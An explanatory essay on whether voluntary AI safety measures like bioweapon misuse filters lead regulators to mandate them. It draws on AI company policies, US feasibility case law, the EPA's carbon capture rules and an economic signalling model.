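# Does voluntary adoption of AI safety measures lead regulators to require them?

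## The question and three possible answers

AI developers take many safety precautions that no law requires. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, publish plans for handling those capabilities, and block some user requests. Carmakers and toolmakers have also taken voluntary precautions, and regulators later made some of these compulsory but not others. People who work on AI policy disagree about which outcome to expect for AI, and about whether a company that adopts a precaution first makes a legal requirement more or less likely.

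Suppose there are five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One starts running a misuse filter, which screens requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks those that would help somebody cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. At a committee hearing, a legislator asks the other four, which have no such filter, why they don't run one if their competitor can.

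The scene is invented, but it is close to real events. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched on filters of this kind in May 2025. When it announced a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the cost to the company had been reasonable and that some other companies had since built similar filters against bioweapons requests.

The developer with the filter is a case of voluntary adoption: a firm puts a safety measure into use although no law requires it to. The legislator is thinking about a mandate, which is a legally binding requirement, in a statute or a regulation, that all covered firms adopt a measure or reach a stated result. Between the two lies technical feasibility, meaning whether the firms that would have to adopt the measure can make it work. (Whether the measure is worth its cost is a separate matter.)

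Mandates differ in how much they require beyond current practice. A codifying rule requires all firms to do what many already do. If four of the five developers ran filters, a statute requiring the fifth to run one would be codifying. A technology-forcing rule demands performance that no product on the market yet delivers, such as a filter that no expert could get past, if nobody had one. The legislator at the hearing faces a case between these two, since one developer has a working filter and the other four have never tried one. Much depends on how strong that one example is as evidence.

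### Feasible, agreed, required

The legislator's question combines three others: whether voluntary adoption is evidence that the measure is feasible, whether it ends the disputes among experts, and whether it leads to a mandate. Answering yes to one does not answer the next, though it is easy to assume that it does.

The first issue is feasibility. Now that one developer has a working filter, the other four can no longer claim that nobody knows how to build one, but this is evidence about only one company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the safety policies that frontier developers now publish and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, gives a personal account of the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep running costs low, and update the filters as those systems changed. They had to deal with customers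 whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. They also had to work with partner companies that offer the models on other platforms, so that the same filters ran there. A developer with fewer staff or more partners might find this much harder. And if one of the five publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy with the filter removed, so that developer may not be able to use this measure at all.

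Even if all five could run the filter, their experts may still disagree about whether the danger is real. Anthropic had hoped that its models' reaching a preset level of capability would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but by its own account the evidence was unclear. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky, whose job was to make the policy work, is himself unsure whether the filters deserved the effort put into them, so the fact that a filter is running will not by itself convince others who have the same doubt.

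Or suppose the doubts clear up, and scientists from all five companies testify that the filter works and that the danger justifies it. The legislature may still pass nothing. Utah's HB 286 shows that feasibility can matter little. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, which they were clearly able to do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts Anthropic as the first company to publish one, in 2023, and 11 others after it. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. But in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. HB 286 did go beyond what developers already did, with other duties including incident reports within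 15 days and child protection plans for popular chatbots. But it is hard to believe that anyone stopped it because developers couldn't write safety plans.

A mandate that follows voluntary adoption may not have been caused by it. If the same near-disaster prompts a developer to run a filter and a legislator to draft a bill, the filter will come first because companies move faster than legislatures. To conclude that adoption contributed to the mandate, we need a reason to think that without it the legislature would have acted later or required less. For example, drafters may have copied the company's practice into the bill, or legislators may have cited it when a lobbyist told them the measure could not be done.

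### Voluntary practice grows into law

On the hopeful view, voluntary adoption is an early stage of lawmaking. Peter Wildeford describes the stages in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI summit of February 2025. First, a single company writes an internal policy. Companies then make joint commitments with governments, as they did at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, where the governments set broad goals and left the companies to work out how to meet them. The methods that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow it, or it proves insufficient, legislators write it into law, perhaps adding requirements that no company had volunteered to meet. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their associations and the federal regulator later built on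 them.

In the five-developer case, the reason for a law is that four developers have not installed filters. If all four installed them the week after the hearing, much of that reason would go away, unless the legislator thought the filters were too weak or feared that the companies would later drop them. So this account predicts a mandate when some developers hold out, but it also implies that the industry could avoid one by adopting filters voluntarily.

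Wildeford adds a route that needs no new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Omitting a precaution that has become common in the industry, and that experts generally endorse, can therefore count against a company.

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives rough dates for a similar path. It covers promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place". Karnofsky expected more companies to make such promises over the following one to two years, then formal standards and outside audits, and, "imaginably" after about two years, regulation based on whatever had proved practical. He also urged policymakers to ask companies about their commitments in hearings and letters, as the legislator in the example does.

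In February 2026 he reported that part of this had happened. The most promising new laws largely required a developer to have a safety policy, but none came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in development. He still thought that, in the politics of the time, regulation could much more easily require what developers already did than what nobody did, because the policymakers involved cared enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry down. This fits Wildeford's account for published documents, but for filters the process has stalled at an earlier stage or has not had time to finish.

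Wildeford himself has doubts. Companies can withdraw a commitment at any time. Google promised in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, then removed the promise in early 2025. Companies that skip precautions can also gain on those that take them, which pushes all of them to skip precautions. And aviation had decades to turn common practices into rules, while AI models have gone from guessing to superhuman performance on some tasks in two or three years. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would and accept the risk of some bad trade-offs.

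### Voluntary practice takes the place of law

The same commitments might prevent legislation. Economists call it forestalling when a firm adopts a measure so that regulators will not impose a stricter one, and they have modeled when doing so is profitable.

Some people think voluntary commitments are better than laws, at least for a while. In 2023 seven AI companies agreed to safety commitments with the White House. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar welcomed the deal in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023), because governments and companies can write and revise commitments much faster than laws. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* noted that a court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political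 advertisements, because the law compelled speech. A law that forced AI companies to open up their data and models might meet the same objection and spend years in litigation, while a voluntary commitment could produce some transparency at once.

Neither of these is an argument against ever passing a law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies, by then 15 of them, meant to keep to their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years after the first signatures, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The delay alone doesn't show whether the commitments reduced the pressure on Congress or Congress would not have acted anyway. Anthropic's explanation fits the second possibility, since it blames a political climate that put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

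Critics think voluntary commitments are a poor substitute for regulation, whatever caused the substitution. Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argues that companies can break their own policies without serious consequences, and that the profit motive gives them reason to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grants that the leading developers have invested more in safety than any law required, but finds that they revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A possible middle course is to let companies choose whether to pledge, but impose a penalty for breaking a pledge, which critics say today's commitments lack. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found that this approach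 led to good outcomes in every scenario studied in a game-theoretic model.

### The standard comes first

Advocates of mandatory audits want regulation to come first. Their 2026 argument also starts from competition. Each of the five developers may suspect that its next model is unsafe, but none can hold it back without losing ground to the others. Disclosure rules do not change this, since a company can publish everything the law requires and still release a model that its own safety staff think is dangerous. The advocates therefore want a safety standard set outside the company, an independent audit before release, and a regulator with the power to block a model that fails. To pass, a developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level.

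An obvious objection is that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a frontier model with much confidence. The advocates regard this as a reason to set the standard now. A company that cannot sell its model until it has the evidence will pay for the research that produces the evidence, and a company that can sell the model anyway will pay for rather little of it. They cite pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and aviation as industries in which the demand for safety came before a mature science of safety. (Wildeford cites aviation for the opposite order. Both orders may well have occurred, for different practices at different dates, so aviation is not much of a tiebreaker.)

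Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the difficulty as a dilemma: AI may come to threaten international security while methods for managing its risks are still immature, but regulating too early could go wrong. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, raised a more practical version, arguing that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

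Anthropic's history offers a small test, because the company set standards for itself before it had the techniques to meet them. Its policy called for strong resistance to jailbreaks, phrasings that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present level of resistance without something like that requirement, and that researchers prioritized the filters largely because of it. This supports the advocates' case. But people understood the policy's later stages to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time available short of something like a pause in development. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not yet reached the level at which the requirement applied. A major reason to have an independent auditor is that it would make that decision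 instead of the company, though some of the pressure would presumably move to the auditor. Setting the standard first looks most promising when the target is hard but within reach, although it can take several years of trying to learn whether a target is achievable.

### Who can impose a mandate

A legislature can require safety measures directly. In the US Congress, the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill as introduced would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but in November 2026 one of its two sponsors proposed to let stricter state laws stand. States may well move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy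 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). State legislators also bargain over what to require. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, legislators removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 as a concession to the bill's opponents.

An agency can impose only the mandates that a statute authorizes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House has asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking agency for AI. If Congress agrees, federal duties for frontier developers will have to come from a statute itself or from existing agencies.

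In the European Union, the AI Act already sets the duties. The European Commission enforces those on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An order to one provider binds only that provider, so it is not yet a mandate in the sense used here. But the AI Office can ask the legislator's question with legal force. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information about model safety and security on August 29, 2026. The recipients reportedly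 included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, and a provider that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

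## How agencies and courts decide that a measure is feasible

American courts have dealt with versions of the legislator's question for half a century. From 1970 onward, Congress told federal agencies to require safety and pollution controls that were "feasible", "adequately demonstrated" or "available", and companies sued when they thought an agency had demanded the impossible. Car safety law uses "practicable", and the EU's AI Act requires marks on AI-generated content "as far as technically feasible". Congress did not write its statutes for AI developers. An agency usually has to prove to a court that companies can meet its requirements, but a legislature that puts a duty into a statute does not. The cases would therefore matter most if a legislature told an agency to set safety requirements for frontier models. Even without that, they show how judges reason from one company's success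 to what its competitors can do.

The parties in these lawsuits repeatedly argue over how many firms must already use the measure, whether a pilot project or a foreign plant counts, who has to prove what, and how much cost matters.

### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes the standards, interpreted this to mean the lowest exposure that industry could achieve technologically and economically, without comparing costs and benefits.

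The plastics industry fought an early standard of this kind, which limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. For years the industry's own limit was 500 parts per million (ppm). Dow Chemical recommended 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry kept its limit at 500. In January 1974 another manufacturer, B.F. Goodrich, reported that three workers from its Louisville plant had died of an extremely rare liver cancer. OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm by emergency order that April, and in October it set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

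In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit upheld a 1 ppm limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride gas, although there was no evidence that any manufacturer had reached that level. A consultant working for the Labor Department had concluded that using engineering to get below 2 to 5 ppm was uncertain or infeasible in plants that made the gas, as was getting below 10 to 15 ppm in PVC plants. Labor unions thought 1 ppm was attainable. The department admitted that the forecasts on every side were "essentially conjectural" and that the plants would not reach the limit for every job in the near future.

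The speed of recent progress and the number of methods that companies had not yet tried persuaded the court. Goodrich had brought average exposure in several plants down from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. The industry had also called the emergency limit of 50 ppm impossible, then made large improvements within weeks. Many companies still sent workers inside the reactors to chip residue off the walls, although machines or high-pressure water could do the job. The court wrote that the Secretary "is not restricted by the status quo" and may set standards that require new technology.

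The ruling upholding OSHA's vinyl chloride standard was narrow. The standard required respirators wherever engineering could not bring exposure down to 1 ppm, so the judges did not have to find that engineering alone could meet that limit. The harm was also beyond doubt, since 13 workers had died. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) noted the opinion's strong emphasis on the danger to workers. A court less sure of the danger might have examined feasibility more closely.

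Five years later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, turned this approach into a more exact test. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about lead in workplace air, it required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could develop and install controls that would meet the limit in most of its operations. A firm could still argue later that one of its operations could not comply. A standard could be economically feasible even if it drove some firms out of business, as long as it did not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry. The court affirmed most of the lead standard but told OSHA to reconsider feasibility for a number of the affected industries, so showing feasibility in one industry did not establish it for the rest.

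The cotton industry then argued that OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. OSHA had estimated that its cotton dust standard would cost the industry $656.5 million. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not require OSHA to show that the benefits justified the cost.

### New factories and power plants

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit emissions from new plants. The limit must be achievable with the best system of emission reduction that "has been adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account.

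In 1971 the EPA limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. Cement manufacturers argued that the agency had not shown the limit was feasible unless existing plants could meet it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Because such limits apply to plants that companies have yet to build, the agency may project from existing technology what new plants will be able to do, as long as it does not rely on a "crystal ball". The more time companies have before a rule applies, the more improvement the agency may assume. The cement rule applied to new plants immediately, which left the EPA little room for prediction.

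The agency had test results from one kiln in Pennsylvania and one in Oregon. The court objected that the EPA had released the details of the tests only in April 1972, four months after adopting the rule, and had then failed to answer the criticism that followed. It did not object to the small number of results. An engineer who reviewed the data on behalf of one manufacturer calculated that a Pennsylvania reading of 0.202 pounds should have been about 0.404, well over the limit. The Oregon kiln had also exceeded the limit until the EPA revised its test method. The court sent the rule back so that the agency could respond. A regulator relying on one developer's misuse filter would face a similar demand to show the test results to the other four developers, and the developer might well resist, since the results could reveal how to get past the filter.

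The court required less of the EPA on cost. The EPA had found that control equipment would make up about 12 percent of the investment in a new plant and 5 to 7 percent of its running costs, and a study for the agency concluded that manufacturers could pass the expense on to customers. The court did not think the EPA needed to calculate whether the cleaner air was worth the expense.

In *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that the system must be adequately demonstrated and the standard must be achievable. A system is adequately demonstrated if it is reasonably reliable and not exorbitantly costly. A standard can be achievable even if plants do not yet routinely meet it, as long as the system is capable of meeting it.

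Even when many plants use a device, the EPA may lack proof that all of them can meet a given emission limit with it. When the D.C. Circuit reviewed the EPA's limits for lime kilns in 1980, by one count 24 percent of kilns used fabric filters, 31 percent used high-energy scrubbers and 8 percent used electrostatic precipitators. The court still sent the limits back because the EPA had not shown that its test results held for the whole industry, whose kilns and raw materials varied.

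### A deadline for cars

Congress can also set the target itself. In 1970 it ordered a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year. No car on the market could meet that target, and the provision became the standard example of a technology-forcing rule. Congress did allow a manufacturer to ask the EPA for a one-year suspension if it had made good-faith efforts and could show that the necessary technology was not available. The EPA refused the carmakers' requests for a suspension, and they sued.

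The burden of proof shifted from the carmakers to the EPA, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The carmakers bore the burden first and met it with data from actual test cars. The EPA had responded with a prediction, calculated from test results and a series of assumptions, that the companies could comply in time. The court held that the agency now had to prove its method of prediction reliable and had failed to do so. The court sent the case back to the EPA without ordering the suspension.

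The court placed this burden on the agency partly because of the harm each kind of mistake would do. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, it could gravely damage a large industry, and the court thought this worse than the extra pollution from an unnecessary delay. With a filter against bioweapons requests, the unnecessary delay could be the worse mistake, since a year without filters might lead to many deaths, while a rule that came too early would cost money and block some harmless requests. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely a bioweapons attack is, and experts disagree about that, so their disagreement can change how much proof of feasibility a court wants.

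After the ruling, the EPA granted the extra year but imposed interim limits, and most American cars of the 1975 model year came with catalytic converters. Further delays pushed the full 90 percent cut to the start of the 1980s. The deadline brought the technology to market, but the carmakers were right that they needed more time to meet the original target.

### Water pollution

The Clean Water Act of 1972 comes closest to turning one firm's practice into a duty for all. In the first of two stages, it required the "best practicable control technology currently available", which the EPA generally judged by the average performance of the best existing plants. In the second, it required the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA can base this second standard on the single best plant in an industry, as the Fifth Circuit confirmed in 1989 in a case about chemical manufacturers.

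The EPA can also use a pilot plant as its model, or a technology from another industry if it explains why the technology will transfer. The statute does not limit the agency to American plants. The EPA has to justify its choice, and a plant can seek a different limit if its circumstances differ fundamentally from those the agency considered. Cost matters more at the first stage, where the agency compares the total cost with the pollution avoided. At the second stage, it must consider cost but does not have to make that comparison.

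### The five developers under each test

| Wording | Firms that must already comply | Pilots and plants elsewhere | Who must prove what | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces: "feasible" | None, if the agency can show how firms will get there | Count as evidence, as do methods from other industries | Agency: the typical firm can comply in most operations | Must not threaten the industry as a whole |
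| New plants: "adequately demonstrated" | One or two can be enough, if their results carry over | Count, unless the system is purely experimental | Agency, with its data open to criticism | Must not be exorbitant |
| 1975 cars: "available" | None, since Congress set the target | Test cars counted | Companies first, then the agency for its predictions | Affects how much proof the court wants |
| Water, second stage: "best available" | One | Pilots count, and the statute does not exclude foreign plants | Agency, with exceptions for unusual plants | Agency considers it without weighing it against benefits |

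Suppose Congress told an agency to require misuse filters, using wording from one of these statutes. Suppose also that one developer has a filter that works and the other four have never tried to build one.

The second stage of the water law would be the most favorable to a mandate. The agency would measure how well the one filter blocks dangerous requests and require all five to match that performance. A developer whose published weights let users remove the filter would have to argue that its circumstances were fundamentally different. Under the first-stage wording, the agency would also have to compare the filter's cost with the harm it prevents, which would be hard to quantify.

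Under the workplace wording, the agency could in principle act even if nobody had a working filter. It would have to show that the typical developer could build one, and the four companies would find it hard to deny this without having tried, much like the PVC manufacturers that still cleaned their reactors by hand. For developers that publish weights, the agency might need separate proof of feasibility, as OSHA did for some industries in the lead case. Or, as OSHA did with respirators, it could require a substitute, such as removing dangerous material from a model's training data.

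The phrase "adequately demonstrated" would lead to a longer dispute. One filter in daily use is probably enough to demonstrate the system. The level of performance would be harder to demonstrate, because the agency would have to publish its tests and explain why the results apply to developers with different models, customers and partner platforms. The agency could assume more improvement if the rule took effect in two years than if it took effect next month.

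If Congress copied the car provision, it would set the required level in the statute, and the four developers would have to prove that they could not reach it in time. The carmakers could show the court results from real attempts. A developer that had never built a filter would have no such evidence and would probably lose. It would have a stronger case if it had tried, failed and kept records, although the good-faith requirement is meant to catch companies that fail on purpose.

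One adopter can be enough to show that a measure is feasible under all of these wordings, and some don't require any. The results differ mostly because the statutes require different kinds of proof that other firms can adopt the measure too.

### Carbon capture at power plants

The EPA has recently reached opposite conclusions about whether the same technology is feasible. In May 2024 it told states to require coal-fired power plants that planned to run past 2038 to cut their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 88.4 percent, starting in January 2032. The EPA based that figure on carbon capture and storage, in which a solvent removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust gas and a pipeline carries it to storage underground. Plants could use any other technology that met the same rate (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2024), but to justify the rate under section 111, the EPA had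 to show that capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated. It relied heavily on Unit 3 of the Boundary Dam power station in Saskatchewan, Canada, which has captured carbon dioxide since 2014.

The unit captured 89.7 percent of its carbon dioxide in a three-day test early in its operation, but it never captured more than 63 percent in any calendar year from 2015 to 2022. The capture system typically took in no more than about 75 percent of the exhaust gas, partly to keep the equipment running reliably. It removed 90 percent of the carbon dioxide from that portion, or 67.5 percent of the total, and outages lowered the yearly figure further.

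In 2024 the EPA treated this as support for its rule. The plant had shown 90 percent capture from most of its gas, and the agency expected repairs and newer solvents to close the gap. EPA (2025), proposing a repeal under a new administration, replied that the operators had already made many of the repairs and the system still fell short. Treating all of the gas might also be harder than treating part of it, because a system is easier to control when some gas can bypass it. The statute requires the agency to review its standards for new plants at least every eight years, and the EPA now argued that if a technology needs longer than that to mature, the agency should wait for the next review.

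The EPA had changed its view of what Boundary Dam proved. Neither argument depended on how many plants had installed the technology, or on Boundary Dam being in Canada. A misuse filter could cause the same dispute if it performed well in a short trial but less well over a year, or if it covered a developer's own app but not its partners' platforms.

No court has decided the dispute over the 2024 rule. Twenty-seven states and many industry groups challenged it, and both the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court declined to suspend it while the case went on. But Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the challengers were likely to win on at least some points. The D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 2024, then put it on hold after the change of administration.

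The EPA published a final repeal on September 17, 2026, effective November 16. According to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), the agency found that 90 percent carbon capture was not adequately demonstrated and cost too much, and that the necessary infrastructure was unlikely to be ready by 2032. Environmental groups sued within hours. They have publicly argued, among other things, that the EPA may not repeal the requirements without replacing them.

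The grounds an agency gives for a repeal can affect whether a mandate based on working examples lasts. Since 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, but they still give some deference to its technical findings. A repeal that rests mainly on the technical record may therefore be easier to defend, according to National Law Review. Deference on technical findings helped OSHA impose a limit nobody had reached, and it can also help the EPA withdraw a limit.

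The two administrations counted the same subsidy in opposite ways. In 2024 the EPA treated a federal tax credit for captured carbon as a reason plants could afford the equipment. EPA (2026) estimated that repeal would save up to $310 billion, and listed as one of the benefits that Americans would no longer have to fund such credits.

A 2015 requirement for partial carbon capture at new coal plants is still in force, but the EPA has proposed to repeal it too, along with its other greenhouse gas standards for power plants. The Korea Times' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026) reports that the agency expects to finish in 2027. The EPA argues that section 111 gives it no authority to regulate these emissions to address climate change. If the courts accept that reading, the number of plants that capture their carbon will not matter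 under section 111.

### Negligence and reasonable care

Courts can also judge a precaution without an agency's involvement, after someone has been hurt. A company is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care, and Wildeford's point about common safety practices rests on this principle. The best-known case on the subject shows that a court can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution even if the precaution is not common.

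In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner responsible for the loss of two coal barges because its tugs had no working radio receivers, although by the court's account only one company made a practice of equipping its tugs with them. The tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing the barges to New York in March 1928 when they met a gale that radio weather reports had warned of. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have supplied receivers, since reliable ones cost little. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is good evidence of what is prudent but does not settle the matter, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device.

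By this reasoning, the four developers without filters could not defend themselves just by pointing out that most of the industry lacked them too. The one developer with a filter would help show that such filters exist and what they cost. The principle also gives companies some protection, since a developer that departs from common practice can still persuade a jury that it had a good reason.

Hand later put the underlying comparison into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Because few precautions remove a risk entirely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose that a filter costs a developer $30 million a year, including lost business, and that an attack would do $100 billion of damage.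 If the filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one in 1,000, it prevents an expected $100 million of damage a year, and leaving it out is negligent. If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, it prevents only $10 million, and leaving it out is not negligent. A plaintiff who points to a competitor's voluntary use of the filter has good evidence of what it costs, but rather poor evidence of how much it lowers the chance of an attack.

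*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes that governments reward AI safety with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and public honors, since mandates face strong political resistance in the United States. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that these rewards could establish best practices as the standard of reasonable care, which regulators could cite when they later act. He also thinks that too little is known about how to make models safe to define that standard fully, and that the rewards would fund some of the missing research.

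A defendant could argue that if competitors adopted a filter because a government credit covered part of its cost, their example is weaker evidence of what a company should do at its own expense. That argument is far less persuasive if the defendant could have claimed the same credit.

Causation is a harder obstacle for plaintiffs. In the tug case, the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in to shelter if he had received such a forecast, so it was fairly easy to link the missing radio to the lost barge. After a biological attack, the victims would have to show that the attacker had used the defendant's model and that a filter would have stopped him. The defendant would reply that the attacker could have gone to any of the other three developers that had no filter.

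## Why a firm might want, or fear, a mandate that follows its example

Courts and agencies treat a competitor's working filter or radio as evidence of what the technology can do. A firm that expects regulators to draw conclusions from its choices may consider this when deciding whether to adopt a technology. Economists have studied this mostly for pollution control. They describe firms that adopt a cleaner technology to encourage a mandate, firms that adopt one to prevent a mandate, and firms that hold back an inexpensive technology for fear that regulators will notice how little it costs.

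### Adopting a measure to bring on a mandate

A mandate usually raises every firm's costs, but a firm can still profit if its competitors' costs rise more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs."

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, gives two examples of firms that supported stricter regulation. DuPont, which made ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, broke with an alliance of CFC producers in the mid-1980s and began lobbying for tighter regulation. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the regulation came. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its 1996 standards on it. Arco supported the new rules, which the regulator brought in from 1992, but the industry association strongly opposed them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which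 suggests but does not prove that Arco gained at its competitors' expense.

It is easier to see why a firm would try this than why a government that cares only about the public's welfare would go along. Denicolò models when such a government would. In the model, two firms sell the same product, and each can use a dirty technology, which harms other people, or a clean one, which does no harm but costs more. One firm, the leader, can run the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. Both firms know what the clean technology costs, but the government does not.

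In the first period there is no mandate, and the leader decides whether to adopt the clean technology. The rival keeps using the dirty one. The rival always loses from a mandate, so nobody would believe its complaints about the cost. The government sees what the leader does, revises its estimate of the cost, and decides whether to require both firms to use the clean technology in the second period.

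Adoption can lead to a mandate only under three assumptions. One is that the leader profits from a mandate even when the clean technology is expensive. If it profited only when the technology was cheap, it could ask for a mandate, and the request would show that the cost was low. Since it profits either way, a request doesn't show this, and the leader has to do something that would be costly for a firm with high costs, which economists call signalling.

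The other two assumptions concern the government. A mandate must benefit society if the cost is low and harm it if the cost is high; otherwise, information about the cost would not matter. The government must also start out too pessimistic about the cost to impose a mandate without new evidence. If it were already willing to impose one, the leader would not need to set an example.

### A worked example

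In Denicolò's numerical example, the dirty technology costs nothing per unit. The clean one costs the leader either 0 or 1/8 per unit, and it always costs the rival 1/4 more than the leader. The price is 1 minus the two firms' total output, and each firm chooses its output to maximize its own profit, given the other's. A firm with unit cost *a*, facing a rival with unit cost *b*, then earns (1 − 2*a* + *b*)²/9. For the leader, this gives the following profits per period:

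| | Clean technology costs the leader 0 | Clean technology costs the leader 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms dirty | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| Only the leader clean | 0.1111 | 0.0625 |
| Mandate, both firms clean | 0.1736 | 0.1406 |

The mandate raises the leader's profit even when the cost is high. The rival then pays 3/8 per unit, and its profit falls from 0.1111 to 0.0156.

When the cost is high, adopting early loses the leader 0.1111 − 0.0625 = 0.0486 in the first period, and a mandate would gain it 0.1406 − 0.1111 = 0.0295 in the second. The weight the leader gives to the second period, δ, can be greater than 1 because the years under a mandate may outnumber the years before it. If adoption were certain to bring a mandate, adopting early would be worthwhile when δ × 0.0295 exceeded 0.0486, or when δ was above 1.65. When the cost is zero, adopting early is always worthwhile because the leader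 loses nothing by it.

If δ is below 1.65, only a low-cost leader adopts, so the government can infer from adoption that the leader's costs are low. It imposes a mandate whenever the leader adopts, and the mandate is always a good one.

Above 1.65, a leader with high costs is tempted to imitate one with low costs. Suppose that δ is 2, that the dirty technology does harm worth 0.2 per unit of output, and that the government initially sees a 0.2 chance that the cost is low. Adding up profits and consumers' gains and subtracting the harm, society gets 0.311 without a mandate. With one, it gets 0.372 if the cost is low and 0.281 if the cost is high. The government should therefore impose a mandate only if it thinks the chance of a low cost is above (0.311 − 0.281)/(0.372 − 0.281), or about 0.33. (The formula for this threshold in the paper's accepted manuscript has a plus sign where the welfare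 figures require a minus, and would give 0.64.)

If a high-cost leader never imitated, adoption would prove that the cost was low, a mandate would be certain, and imitating would be profitable. If it always imitated, the government would learn nothing from adoption, would still put the probability of a low cost at 0.2, and would do nothing, so imitating would waste money. The high-cost leader therefore imitates just often enough that the government, on seeing adoption, is indifferent between imposing a mandate and doing nothing. That requires 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*x*) = 0.33, where *x* is the probability of imitation, so *x* is about 0.51. The government responds to adoption with a mandate just often enough to make the high-cost leader indifferent between imitating and not. If *z* is the probability of that response, then 2*z* × 0.0295 = 0.0486, and *z* is about 0.82.

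Now imagine 100 industries like this one. In 20 of them the cost is low, and all 20 leaders adopt. In the other 80 the cost is high, and about 40 leaders adopt anyway. The government imposes about 50 mandates, and about 33 of them do more harm than good. The benefits of the 17 good mandates only just make up for the harm, so in the second period society does no better than if the government had ignored adoption altogether. (There is also an equilibrium in which the government never responds to adoption and no leader adopts. Denicolò considers it less reasonable.)

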